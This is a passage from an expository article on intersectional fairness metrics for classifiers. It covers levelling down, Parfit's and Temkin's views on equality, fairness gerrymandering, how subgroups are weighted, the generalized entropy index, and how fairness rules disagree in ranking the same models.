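Their alternative, α-intersectional fairness, is a weighted average of an absolute term and a relative term. (This α has nothing to do with the α of CVaR.) Write e_w for the worst-off subgroup's error rate and e_b for the best-off subgroup's. In their preprint, the score is

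α · e_w + (1 − α) · e_b / e_w

with lower scores meaning fairer models. The relative term runs the wrong way. It equals 1, its highest value, when the two error rates are equal, and it falls as they move apart. Maheshwari, Bellet and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data Generation for Intersectional Fairness by Leveraging Hierarchical Group Structure*, give the same formula.

The intended term was probably 1 − e_b/e_w. The 2023 paper says that the preference between the two example models switches at an α of about 0.81, which is correct with this term. With the printed formula, the wide-gap model is preferred at every α. But the experiments seem to have used the printed formula. In one of them, a model with average false positive rates of 8 and 36 percent scored 0.31 at α = 0.5. For these rates, the printed formula gives 0.29 and the corrected one gives 0.57.

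At α = 0.5, the two versions score the four classifiers as follows:

| Relative term | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e_b / e_w (printed) | 0.317 | 0.354 | 0.625 | 0.325 |
| 1 − e_b / e_w (corrected) | 0.483 | 0.426 | 0.125 | 0.425 |

The printed version ranks C last, although C is the only model with equal error rates. It also ranks A above D, which differs from A only in making fewer errors in the fourth subgroup. The corrected version avoids both mistakes but rewards levelling down. It ranks C above D at every α below 1, because the worst-off subgroup's error rate is the same in both and only the gap differs. It also favours the narrow-gap model in the original example at α = 0.5, the recommended default, and at α = 0.75, which Maheshwari and colleagues suggest when mistakes harm some groups more than others. Adding the worst-off subgroup's error rate to a measure of the gap doesn't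 prevent levelling down unless the combined score is also monotonic.

### What the benchmark found

The paper's benchmark is more useful than its formula because it reports the rates for the best-off and worst-off subgroups separately. Maheshwari and colleagues trained neural networks on four datasets, one of tweets, one of photographs of faces and two of written answers to psychological questionnaires. They compared four fairness methods with a baseline trained only for accuracy. Every model, including the baseline, could be trained on data rebalanced across subgroups. They conclude that the fairness methods brought no consistent improvement.

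They count a method as levelling down if either the best-off or the worst-off subgroup does worse than under the baseline. This is too broad, since it includes cases where the worst-off subgroup gains. On the face images, for example, one method cut the highest false positive rate from 36 to 34 percent while the lowest rose from 8 to 9. Using the published averages, we can sort all 32 comparisons (four methods, four datasets, and both true and false positive rates) more finely:

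| Change from the baseline | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Worst-off subgroup gains, best-off doesn't lose | 13 |
| Worst-off gains, best-off loses | 4 |
| Best-off gains, worst-off loses | 2 |
| Neither gains, at least one loses, and the gap narrows | 3 |
| Neither gains, at least one loses, and the gap widens | 10 |

The paper's definition covers the 19 comparisons in the last four rows. Only the three in the fourth row are levelling down in the strict sense, with the gap measured by differential fairness. In the clearest case, a method called FairGrad, applied to the face images, raised the lowest false positive rate from 8 to 14 percent and the highest from 36 to 39, while differential fairness improved slightly, from 0.36 to 0.34. Far more often, a method that helped neither the best-off nor the worst-off group also failed to narrow the gap.

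Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between the five runs behind each average. The best-off subgroup under one model also may not be the best-off under another. Still, the worst-off subgroup did better in only 17 of the 32 comparisons.

The methods worked better with fewer subgroups. When the face images had one sensitive feature, all the methods helped the worst-off subgroup, and the best beat the baseline by 26 percentage points. With four features, only one method beat the baseline, by 3 points. Maheshwari and colleagues attribute the decline to the smaller number of training examples in each subgroup.

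### Evidence since 2024

To make up for the missing examples, the 2024 follow-up generated artificial data for small subgroups from the larger groups that contain them, so that data on Black men and on men under 45 could help to produce examples of Black men under 45. On the face images, the lowest false positive rate fell from 6 to 2 percent and the highest from 34 to 21. This apparent levelling up may well have meant more errors for people with a positive true label, because balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, fell from 81 to 76 percent. If false positives fell overall, the true positive rate must have dropped by more than 10 points.

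For tables of personal data, such as those lenders and employers use, the best evidence points to trade-offs between groups. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight fairness methods on 44 tasks, built from five datasets and four types of model. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's true positive rate rose substantially in 22 to 88 percent of tasks, and the advantaged group's fell substantially in 25 to 63 percent. Methods that improved fairness more tended to produce larger gains for the disadvantaged group and larger losses for the advantaged group. Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern and contrast it with the levelling down that others had found in images and text.

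Their last experiment, however, supports Mittelstadt and colleagues. They applied the leading method only to the disadvantaged groups and left everyone else's predictions alone. The disadvantaged groups still gained, the advantaged groups lost nothing, and accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. Much of the advantaged groups' loss therefore seems to have been unnecessary. The overall selection rate was about one percentage point higher, which matters if the number of loans or jobs is fixed.

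Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, found one method that appears to level down. The audits covered four prediction tasks with US census data, including income and employment, and compared subgroups by race, sex and both together. The method, due to Hardt and colleagues, sets a separate decision threshold for each group to achieve equalised odds. It lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both across the whole population and in the worst-off subgroup. Balanced accuracy fell by 5.7 points across the whole population and 3.2 points in the worst-off subgroup.

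Tomar gives a geometric reason. Each group has a range of true and false positive rates that its thresholds can achieve, and a predictor with equal rates must stay within the range that all the groups share. Where the model separates positive from negative cases poorly in one group, the rates in the other groups have to worsen to match.

The method also often hid harm from an ordinary audit. In 94 percent of the cases where it narrowed a gap by race or by sex, it widened the corresponding intersectional gap or lowered the worst-off intersectional subgroup's accuracy. As a baseline, retraining an ordinary model with a different random seed produced the same pattern 55 percent of the time. The other methods together produced it 47 percent of the time. Fewer than 2 percent of the threshold method's improvements kept accuracy within one point of the ordinary model's. Among those, the pattern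 appeared 62 percent of the time, which Tomar couldn't distinguish from the baseline. A rule that rejects large losses of accuracy would therefore have excluded nearly all the harmful cases.

*FairSelect* (2026) supports the weaker conclusion that fairness methods are unreliable. Methods applied one at a time improved fairness in only a minority of runs, and in many runs they had no effect or widened subgroup disparities. Some combinations of methods improved both fairness and predictive performance.

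Levelling down can also happen outside the model. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform that must show an important advertisement, such as one for a job, equally often to two groups. When other advertisers compete strongly for the same users, the platform does best by showing the advertisement less to the better-served group, which helps neither group. Requiring the total number of showings to stay constant prevents this, because any showing one group loses must go to the other.

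Meta faced a similar rule in practice, after a legal settlement over discrimination in its ad delivery. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) tested the resulting system with real advertisements. The system reduced the variance measured under the settlement, but it raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw advertisements for opportunities. The settlement did not require Meta to keep the total audience constant.

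### Parfit's objection and Temkin's reply

Nobody in these studies recommends levelling down, and philosophers disagree about whether it achieves anything at all. Derek Parfit stated the best-known objection in *Equality or Priority?* If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be an improvement in one respect, however it happens. Suppose some people are blind and a disaster blinds everyone else. Someone who values equality for its own sake has to say that the disaster made things better in one way, because it removed the inequality in sight, even though nobody is better off. To many people this seems absurd.

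The objection relies on a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can't be better, even in one respect, unless it is better for someone. Larry Temkin rejects this premise. As one counterexample, he argues that something is wrong when wicked people flourish more than good people, even if this is worse for nobody. If outcomes can be worse in that way, they can also be worse because they are unequal. Temkin therefore accepts that blinding everyone would be better in one respect, but he still thinks it would be terrible overall, because equality isn't the only thing that matters.

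Temkin's position corresponds closely to an aggregator that adds a deviation to the mean. The deviation measures the respect in which C is better than D, and the total determines whether C is better overall. Under CVaR at α = 0.5, equality counts in C's favour, but C still ranks well below D. Monotonicity is therefore compatible with valuing equality for its own sake, provided that equality never justifies a change that helps nobody. Someone who accepts Parfit's objection could use the same aggregator for a different reason, for example that errors matter more when they fall on people who already suffer many of them.

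Mittelstadt and colleagues think their case doesn't depend on how this argument is resolved. Few philosophers are strict egalitarians, so most would need some further benefit to justify levelling down. Mittelstadt and colleagues also point out that levelling down can harm the people it was supposed to help. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Black and white residents then had equal access, but the closure expressed contempt for the Black residents who had sought equal access.

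There can be better reasons for levelling down. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's exclusion of same-sex couples was in dispute. No couple gained directly, but many gay and lesbian residents saw the suspension as support for their cause. It was temporary and meant to help extend the right to everyone. Needlessly high error rates in a classifier rarely serve any such purpose.

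### Reasons to keep measuring the gap

Mittelstadt and colleagues consider gap measures helpful for diagnosis but object to using them to decide which model to deploy. An aggregator can't replace them for diagnosis. At α = 0.5, CVaR gives D a score of 17.5 percent, the same score as a classifier with an error rate of 17.5 percent in every subgroup. Only a deviation measure shows that D serves one subgroup much worse than the others, which is a reason to check that subgroup's data. If a company replaced the narrow-gap model in Maheshwari and colleagues' example with the wide-gap one, everyone might benefit, but an auditor would still want to know why the gap had tripled.

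Discrimination is also comparative. To show that an employer treated women worse than men, we have to compare the two groups, and the employer's overall accuracy is irrelevant. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), men challenged a US rule that gave certain spousal benefits to women only. As Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the case, the Supreme Court found that the injury was the stigma of unequal treatment, so withdrawing the benefits from women could remedy it. Even someone who dislikes that remedy needs a comparative measure to find the violation.

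The last reason applies to positional benefits, whose value to one person depends on how much others have. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that making an advantaged group worse off can then be justified, as when a college cuts lavish funding for men's sport to pay for women's. They think this seldom applies to goods like accurate cancer screening, since a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another.

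For a positional case, suppose that each of the four subgroups has 1,000 qualified applicants, that every error is a wrongful rejection, and that applicants who pass the screening enter a lottery for 1,000 places. Under D, 900 applicants pass from each of the first three subgroups and 750 from the fourth, so the fourth can expect 1,000 × 750/3,450, or about 217 places. Under C, 750 pass from each subgroup, and the fourth can expect 250. Its error rate is unchanged, but it gains about 33 places because fewer applicants from the other subgroups pass. The move from D to C is therefore a transfer of places, not levelling down. A deviation measure on the error rates reflects this gain, but the maximum error rate does not. The maximum would reflect it if the loss counted missed places instead of failed screenings, because the fourth subgroup's share of applicants without a place falls from 78 to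 75 percent.

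## Choosing the subgroups and their weights

In the lottery example, we can see the fourth subgroup's disadvantage only because someone divided the applicants into those four subgroups. Dividing the same people differently can change the score, even though no prediction changes. The score also depends on each subgroup's weight.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Suppose classifier B's four equally large subgroups are men and women of two races, with these error rates:

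| | Black | White | Both races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 12% | 28% | 20% |
| Women | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Both sexes | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Men and women have the same error rate, and so do Black and white people, so every deviation measure is zero by sex and by race. But across the four intersectional subgroups, the error rates have a range of 16 points and a standard deviation of 8 points. CVaR at α = 0.5 is 20 percent by sex or by race, but 28 percent for the intersectional subgroups.

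Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, race and sex are independent and evenly split, and a classifier selects all Black men, all white women and nobody else. It selects half of each sex and half of each race, so it satisfies demographic parity for each feature alone, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man. The name refers to drawing electoral districts that look fair but give one party a systematic advantage, as *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) explains.

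Checking the intersections of sex and race solves the problem for those two features, but each of the four subgroups could still contain another such pattern by age or disability. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) cites Höltgen and Williamson (2023) to point out that there are a great many ways to define a grouping, and connects this to the reference class problem in the philosophy of probability. One person belongs to many classes, and the probability we assign to that person depends on the class we choose. A Black woman in the table faces an error rate of 20 percent as a woman, 20 percent as a Black person and 28 percent as a Black woman. All three figures are correct, so we can't choose between them from the data alone.

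### Which limits carry over to larger groups

If a score for the intersectional subgroups is below some limit, the limit may or may not hold for men and women as a whole. Foulds and colleagues prove that it does for differential fairness, their log-ratio measure. A larger group's rate is the average of its subgroups' rates, weighted by size, so it lies between the lowest and highest of them. Merging subgroups therefore can't raise the largest ratio, the range or the maximum.

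Their example is a university that admits applicants of two genders and two races:

| | Gender A | Gender B | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 93.1% | 86.7% | 88.2% |
| Race 2 | 73.0% | 68.8% | 72.0% |
| Both races | 78.0% | 82.6% | |

Gender A has the higher admission rate within each race but the lower rate overall, because most applicants of gender A belong to the race with the lower admission rate. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Differential fairness is 1.51 for the four intersections of race and gender, 0.87 for race alone and 0.23 for gender alone. The limit for the intersections therefore also holds for each attribute alone, even though the gender gap changes direction when the races are combined.

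An upper limit on any convex, law-invariant measure that weights subgroups by their population shares also holds after we merge subgroups. These measures include the standard deviation, the mean absolute deviation and CVaR. As shown earlier, splitting a group into equal parts can't lower such a measure, so merging them can't raise it. The same is true of unequal parts, because we can treat subgroups that make up 30 and 70 percent of a group as three and seven equal pieces.

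The guarantee can fail if every subgroup has the same weight regardless of size. Suppose white men and Black women each make up 49 percent of a population, with error rates of 10 and 30 percent, while Black men and white women each make up 1 percent and have error rates of 20 percent. With equal weights, the standard deviation of the four subgroups' error rates is 7.1 points. Grouped by sex alone, the rates are 10.2 percent for men and 29.8 percent for women, and the standard deviation is 9.8 points. The predictor would therefore meet a limit of 8 points for the four subgroups but exceed it for the two sexes. The guarantee also fails for the share of subgroup pairs whose error rates differ by more than 10 points, which is one in six for the four subgroups and 100 percent for the sexes.

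### How much each subgroup counts

The choice between weighting subgroups equally and by population share matters most when one subgroup is small. Suppose three subgroups make up 30, 38 and 30 percent of the population and have error rates of 5, 10 and 15 percent. A fourth makes up the remaining 2 percent. The table shows how the scores change when the fourth subgroup's error rate rises from 10 to 40 percent.

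| Measure | Population shares | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation | 3.0 to 3.8 | 2.5 to 11.3 |
| Standard deviation | 3.9 to 5.7 | 3.5 to 13.5 |
| CVaR at α = 0.75 | 15 to 17 | 15 to 40 |

With population shares as weights, the mean absolute deviation rises by less than a point, and the fourth subgroup accounts for 15 percent of the final value. With equal weights, the mean absolute deviation more than quadruples, and the fourth subgroup accounts for half of the final value. The range doesn't use weights, so it rises from 10 to 35 points in either case.

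Monnier and colleagues explain the reasons for each kind of weight. Weighting by sample size limits the influence of small subgroups, whose measured rates are noisier. Weighting by the inverse of size gives small subgroups more influence, for people who worry that these groups are less visible and more exposed to discrimination.

The weights may also change the mean with which a deviation measure compares each subgroup. At the end of the example, the error rate in the whole population is 10.6 percent, while the plain average of the four subgroup rates is 17.5 percent. A one-sided measure would therefore count the subgroup with a rate of 15 percent as disadvantaged if it used the population rate, but not if it used the plain average. Monnier and colleagues describe their reference as the mean performance of all subgroups, which suggests the plain average, but their formula uses the population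 rate.

With inverse weights, the small fourth subgroup gets 84 percent of the total weight. If we also use these weights to compute the mean, it rises to 35.3 percent, close to that subgroup's own error rate, and the mean absolute deviation is only 7.9 points. That is lower than with equal weights, although the aim was to give the small subgroup more influence. If we keep the population's error rate as the reference, the weighted average distance is 25.4 points. A fixed reference is therefore better for emphasising small subgroups.

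Weights can also depend on how many features two subgroups differ in. Monnier and colleagues suggest that a gap between young white men and young white women may seem less severe than an equal gap between young white men and older non-white women, so an analyst might give the second gap more weight. They also mention giving extra weight to gaps that involve a particularly important feature.

However, weighting each gap by the number of differing features makes gerrymandering look better. In the table for classifier B, all four gaps of 16 points are between subgroups that differ in one feature, and the subgroups that differ in both have equal rates, so the weighted total is 4 × 16 = 64. If both groups of men instead had a rate of 12 percent and both groups of women 28 percent, two of the four gaps would be between subgroups that differ in both features, and the total would be 2 × 16 + 2 ×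 2 × 16 = 96. Without the weights, both patterns score 64. One could just as well argue for the opposite weights, since a gap between people who differ only in race is easier to attribute to race.

### Multiplying the gap by the group's size

Kearns and colleagues build group size into the definition of unfairness. For each group, they multiply its share of the population by the distance between its rate and the overall rate, and they require that the product never exceed a limit γ (gamma). They define this for selection rates and false positive rates, but the same calculation works for error rates. If a group has share p and error rate L_1, and everyone else has error rate L_0, the product is

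p · |L_1 − m| = p(1 − p) · |L_1 − L_0|

where m is the overall error rate. The right-hand side stays the same if we swap the group with the rest of the population, so the rule is lenient towards very large groups as well as very small ones.

In the example with the 2 percent subgroup, the four products are 1.7, 0.2, 1.3 and 0.6 points, which add up to the share-weighted mean absolute deviation of 3.8. The largest product belongs to the subgroup with the lowest error rate, 5 percent, because that subgroup is large. The 2 percent subgroup has a 40 percent error rate, but its product is only the third largest. A 2 percent subgroup cannot have a product above 2 points, so it meets a limit of γ = 0.02 whatever its error rate.

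Kearns and colleagues include the multiplication because, without it, an auditor would need reliable estimates for groups with very few members. Foulds and colleagues object that it gives too little protection to minorities, who often suffer most from discrimination. In their toy example, a majority has an 80 percent chance of a favourable outcome and a minority has a 10 percent chance. The product is 17.5 points if the minority is half of the population, 6.3 if it is a tenth and 0.7 if it is a hundredth, while differential fairness is the same in all three cases.

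The difference also appeared when Foulds and colleagues trained classifiers on COMPAS, a standard dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. An ordinary classifier was 70.0 percent accurate and scored 0.062 on the rule of Kearns and colleagues, and its largest ratio between subgroups' outcome rates was about 2.5. Training for that rule cut the score to 0.017 but lowered the ratio only to about 2.3, with 69.0 percent accuracy. Training for differential fairness cut the score to 0.015 and the ratio to about 1.2, with 68.6 percent accuracy. On these data, protecting the small subgroups as well lowered accuracy by only another 0.4 percentage points.

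Multiplying by size also means that larger groups can exceed a limit that every subgroup within them meets. Suppose there are four equally large subgroups, and men of both races have error rates of 10 percent and women of both races 30 percent. Each subgroup's rate is 10 points from the overall rate of 20 percent, so its product is 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 points, but the product for women as a whole is 0.5 × 10 = 5. An auditor must therefore check the larger groups separately. Ten two-valued features define 1,024 subgroups at the finest level, but 59,048 groups in all if we include those defined by only some of the features.

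Kearns and colleagues treat the search as a learning problem, which avoids checking every group. If a simple rule based on the sensitive features can predict whom the classifier selects, that rule describes a group whose selection rate is unusually high or low. Finding the best such rule is computationally hard in the worst case, but standard learning algorithms often find good ones. During training, one algorithm finds the group with the largest product, and another adjusts the classifier to reduce it.

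They tested this on 1,994 US communities, predicting which had high rates of violent crime. They counted as a group any set of communities that a weighted sum of 18 features, mostly about race, could separate from the rest. The classifiers ranged from 12 percent error with a largest product of 0.025 to 21 percent error with a largest product close to zero. Predicting low crime everywhere would have given about 30 percent error. A product of 0.025 is hard to interpret because it could mean a 10-point gap for a group with a quarter of the population or a 50-point gap for a group with a twentieth.

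### When each person is a subgroup

We could keep dividing the population until each subgroup contained one person. With zero-one loss and a classifier that makes no random choices, each person's error rate is then either 0 or 100 percent. If the overall error rate is e, then

standard deviation = √(e(1 − e))

which is 35.7 points for classifier A, 40 for B, 43.3 for C and 34.4 for D. C has equal subgroup risks, yet it now has the highest deviation of the four, simply because it makes the most errors. As long as e is below one half, ranking classifiers by this deviation is the same as ranking them by accuracy. The score no longer contains any information about who bears the errors.

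Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassifies, so only a perfect classifier could be fair to every possible group. They therefore consider only groups that reasonably simple rules can define. They also discuss an earlier definition of individual fairness that equalises error rates across individuals, where the rates come from the classifier's random choices. Meeting this definition requires assumptions about how the true labels arise.

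The variance over single people equals the variance between the four subgroups plus the average variance within them. For A, with e written as a fraction, the total is e(1 − e) = 0.1275, of which 0.0075 lies between the subgroups and 0.12 within them. For C, all of the variance lies within the subgroups.

### Inequality within subgroups

Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, use a split of this kind to connect fairness between groups with fairness between individuals. They begin with a benefit function, which assigns a number to each person's outcome. If 1 stands for the desirable label, such as a loan, and 0 for the undesirable one, a person's benefit is

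b = prediction − true label + 1

A person who gets the label they deserve has a benefit of 1. In lending, someone who gets a loan they don't deserve has a benefit of 2, and someone wrongly refused one has 0. Other benefit functions correspond to other base metrics. With demographic parity, for example, everyone who gets the loan has a benefit of 1 and everyone else has 0.

They then apply the generalized entropy index, which economists use to measure income inequality. For n people with mean benefit μ, and a constant a other than 0 or 1, the index is

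[(b_1/μ)^a + … + (b_n/μ)^a − n] / (n·a·(a − 1))

The generalized entropy index is zero when everyone has the same benefit, and it falls when benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one without reversing their order. Doubling every benefit leaves the index unchanged, so it depends on the ratios between benefits, unlike Williamson and Menon's measures. The index has a separate formula at a = 1, where economists call it the Theil index, as *Impacts of Individual Fairness on Group Fairness from the Perspective of Generalized Entropy* (2022) notes. Speicher and colleagues use a = 2 in their experiments, which makes the index half of (standard deviation / μ)².

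The index is exactly the sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. We compute the between-group part by replacing each person's benefit with their group's mean benefit and recalculating the index. The within-group part is a weighted sum of each group's own index, with weights (n_g/n)·(μ_g/μ)^a, where group g has n_g members and mean benefit μ_g.

Speicher and colleagues illustrate the index with two classifiers, here called P and Q, and ten people in three groups. These are the benefits:

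| | P | P's group mean | Q | Q's group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 2 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 1, 0, 2, 2 | 1.25 | 2, 0, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0, 2, 1, 1 | 1 |

The overall index is 0.2 for P and 0.3 for Q. Inequality between the groups contributes 0.025 to P's score, and inequality within them contributes 0.175. Q has no inequality between groups, because all three have a mean benefit of 1, so its whole score comes from inequality within them. Someone who compared only the groups' mean benefits would prefer Q, although its benefits are more unequal overall.

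Speicher and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare two classifiers that meet the same accuracy requirement, one that minimises the overall index and one that minimises only the between-group part. If their between-group parts differ, the second classifier must have more inequality within groups, and this increase must outweigh the reduction between groups. Otherwise the second classifier would also minimise the overall index. The theorem compares only these two optimal classifiers, so it doesn't imply that every reduction in inequality between groups increases inequality within them.

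In one experiment, Speicher and colleagues used COMPAS data and Zafar and colleagues' method for equalising false negative rates between white and non-white defendants. As they tightened the method's constraint, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily. Over part of the range, the overall index rose too, even though inequality between the groups fell.

They also found that the between-group part was usually a tiny fraction of the total. For logistic regression on the same data, with groups defined by sex and race, the overall index reached almost 0.6 as they varied the selection threshold, while the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01. Its share grew as they added features to define the groups. They prove that dividing groups more finely can never lower the between-group part, because some of the inequality within the original groups becomes inequality between the new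 ones.

These results partly reflect accuracy. When false positives and false negatives are equally common, the mean benefit is 1 and the index at a = 2 is exactly half the error rate. P is wrong about four of the ten people and Q about six, so their indices are 0.2 and 0.3. A fairness constraint may therefore raise the overall index simply because the classifier makes more mistakes.

A much less accurate classifier can also get a lower, and so fairer, score on the index. Suppose only 10 percent of applicants deserve a loan and the lender can't tell them apart from the rest. Refusing everyone is right 90 percent of the time and scores 0.056, while accepting everyone is right 10 percent of the time and scores 0.012. The second score is lower because most people then have a benefit of 2, which makes the remaining differences smaller relative to the mean. Speicher and colleagues acknowledge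 that the fairest classifier by their index can be arbitrarily less accurate than the best one. The split can still reveal very unequal treatment behind equal group averages, but the overall index is a poor training target on its own.

### When subgroups contain different cases

All the measures so far treat equal subgroup risks as the ideal. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) argues that we should often expect even the best possible predictor to perform unequally across subgroups. Suppose the best predictor is wrong about 5 percent of clear medical scans and 40 percent of blurred ones, whatever the patient's age. If 90 percent of younger patients' scans are clear but only 60 percent of older patients' are, the error rate is 8.5 percent for younger patients and 19 percent for older ones.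 No other predictor based on the same scans does better for either group, so equalising the error rates would require more mistakes about younger patients.

A difference in how common the condition is can have the same effect. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *On Demographic Group Fairness Guarantees in Deep Learning*, write a subgroup's error rate as

share of positives × false negative rate + share of negatives × false positive rate

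Suppose a test misses 30 percent of sick people and falsely flags 5 percent of healthy people in both subgroups. If 10 percent of one subgroup and 40 percent of the other are sick, their overall error rates are 7.5 and 15 percent. Reducing the gap in overall risk doesn't necessarily limit the gaps in true and false positive rates, though Luo and colleagues also suggest that it does. Suppose half of each subgroup is sick. If one subgroup has a false negative rate of 30 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent, and the other has the reverse, both have an overall error rate of 20 percent.

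In the scan example, equalising the error rates would be levelling down. Fairness risk measures never reward levelling down, so the objection is much stronger against deviation measures than against them.

Pfohl and colleagues propose controlled evaluation as a supplement to ordinary subgroup comparisons. An analyst reweights the whole population to match a subgroup in some respect, such as the mix of clear and blurred scans, and compares the resulting error rate with the subgroup's own. With the older patients' mix of scans, the whole population would have an error rate of 19 percent, the same as theirs, so the mix explains the gap. If older patients had still had a higher error rate, the analyst would need to look for another cause.

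The right variable to match on depends on why the subgroups differ. Matching on the input features works when people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label in every subgroup. Pfohl and colleagues tested this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. The features explained much of the difference in performance when the model predicted income, but generally not when it predicted public health insurance coverage. In the insurance task, giving the model each person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly all the groups.

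Controlled evaluation can also make a bad model look acceptable. If the predictor were wrong about half of all blurred scans in both age groups, matching on the mix would again explain the whole gap, even if a better predictor were available. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They also assume that the data represent the people the model will serve and that the recorded labels are correct. If doctors have missed more illness in one subgroup, ordinary and controlled comparisons will both fail to show it without further assumptions about the missing diagnoses.

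Foulds and colleagues reject the idea that differences between subgroups' distributions are usually legitimate. They give the example of a model that predicts students' grades for college admissions. Poverty, racism and chronic stress can lower a student's grades, so an accurate prediction may pass an earlier injustice on to the admissions decision. Foulds and colleagues therefore treat equal outcomes as the default. They also offer a version of differential fairness for cases where a difference has an acceptable explanation, such as which department people apply to. This version compares subgroups within each department and reports the worst result.

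The gap harms older patients even when it can be explained, because they still get the wrong diagnosis more than twice as often. The best predictor is only the best for the available scans, and a hospital that retook the blurred ones could lower older patients' error rate without raising anyone else's.

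## How the rules disagree about the same classifiers

Even after an auditor has chosen the base metric, the subgroups and their weights, the choice of meta-metric can decide which of two classifiers looks fairer, as it did for classifiers A and B. To find out the extent of such reversals, Monnier and colleagues compared rules on a few invented profiles (lists with one base-metric value for each subgroup), seven trained models and a large random sample.

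### Four profiles with the same extremes

Each invented profile gives the true positive rates of four subgroups. In one profile all four rates are equal, and every rule ranks it as the fairest. The other four profiles are unequal in different ways, but each has a lowest rate of 0.1 and a highest rate of 0.9. The largest pairwise gap is therefore 0.8 in all four, so a rule based only on that gap gives them the same score.

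Monnier and colleagues then ranked the profiles by four other rules and got four different orders. For any two profiles, they could find two rules that ranked them in opposite orders.

One of the unequal profiles has one subgroup far from three others that share the same rate. Another has two blocks of subgroups. In a third, the rates rise gradually and no two are equal. This gradual profile ranked first under the rule that squares the pairwise gaps and last under the rule that counts the gaps above a threshold. A profile with two subgroups halfway between the extremes behaves the same way. The table shows how eight rules score made-up rates with these shapes, in percentage points except in the last three rows.

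| Rule | Isolated: 10, 90, 90, 90 | Two blocks: 10, 10, 90, 90 | Gradual: 10, 37, 63, 90 | Middle pair: 10, 50, 50, 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Largest distance from the mean | 60 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Sum of distances from the mean | 120 | 160 | 106 | 80 |
| Sum of pairwise gaps | 240 | 320 | 266 | 240 |
| Root of the summed squared gaps | 139 | 160 | 119 | 113 |
| Share of gaps above 10 points | 50% | 67% | 100% | 83% |
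| Share of gaps above 30 points | 50% | 67% | 50% | 83% |
| Share of gaps above 60 points | 50% | 67% | 17% | 17% |

The middle pair does well when we square the gaps because it has only one gap of 80 points and four of 40. But with a threshold of 30 points, all five gaps count equally, and the pair comes last. If we raise the threshold to 60 points, only the 80-point gap counts, and the pair ties for first.

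These differences affect when a developer stops improving a model. Monnier and colleagues point out that someone who measures squared gaps might accept their fourth profile, while someone who counts large gaps would keep working and move towards the isolated profile. The developer could get there from the middle pair by raising both middle subgroups from 50 to 90 percent or by cutting both to 10 percent. Both changes give the same score, so counting large gaps can also reward levelling down.

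### Seven models trained on the same data

For the second test, Monnier and colleagues trained seven models on the Adult income data. Three were support vector classifiers with different kernels (linear, polynomial and radial basis function, or RBF), which determine the shape of the boundary between the predicted classes. The others were a decision tree and three methods that combine many trees (bagging, a random forest and gradient boosting). All seven used the default settings of the scikit-learn library. The base metric was again the true positive rate, here the share of high earners the model correctly identifies, in each of ten subgroups defined by sex and race.

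Each of the seven models was fairest by at least one rule. The RBF classifier ranked first by mutual information and by the largest pairwise gap, but last by every threshold indicator. The decision tree did poorly on the rules that add up or square the gaps, but had the smallest share of pairwise gaps above 0.2.

A model can have the smallest maximum gap and also the most large gaps. Suppose one model has a true positive rate of 40 percent in five subgroups and 75 percent in the other five. Its largest gap is 35 points, but 25 of its 45 gaps are that large, so 56 percent of them exceed a threshold of 30 points. Another model has a rate of 60 percent in nine subgroups and zero in the tenth. Its largest gap is 60 points, but only nine of its 45 gaps, or 20 percent, exceed the threshold. The first model is therefore fairer than the second by the largest gap but less fair by the share of large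 gaps.

The experiment shows that reversals can happen with real models, but not how often they matter. It covers one dataset and one base metric, and nobody had tuned the models for accuracy or fairness. Ranks also leave out the size of the differences. Two models may swap places because their scores differ in the third decimal, and either would then be a reasonable choice.

Sampling noise can also affect the rankings, because the true positive rate depends only on a subgroup's high earners. If the test data contain five of them, one more correct prediction raises the rate by 20 points, which could easily reorder seven similar models. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes measures of whether a subgroup's disparity is large enough to distinguish from sampling noise. Without such a check, the rules may disagree on the Adult data partly because some are more sensitive than others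 to a few noisy rates.

### How often random profiles change places

To measure disagreement more systematically, Monnier and colleagues drew 1,000 random profiles with four subgroups and another 1,000 with eight. They scored every profile with several rules and compared the resulting rankings by Kendall's rank correlation, τ (tau):

τ = share of pairs ranked in the same order − share of pairs ranked in opposite orders

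The correlation between two rules equals 1 when they agree about every pair of profiles and −1 when they disagree about every pair. The correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 with four subgroups and from 0.49 to 0.79 with eight.

If we ignore ties, the shares of pairs on which two rules agree and disagree add up to 1, so the rules disagree about a fraction (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs. That is 6.5 to 13.5 percent of pairs for four subgroups and 10.5 to 25.5 percent for eight. Correlations mostly kept falling as the number of subgroups rose to 20.

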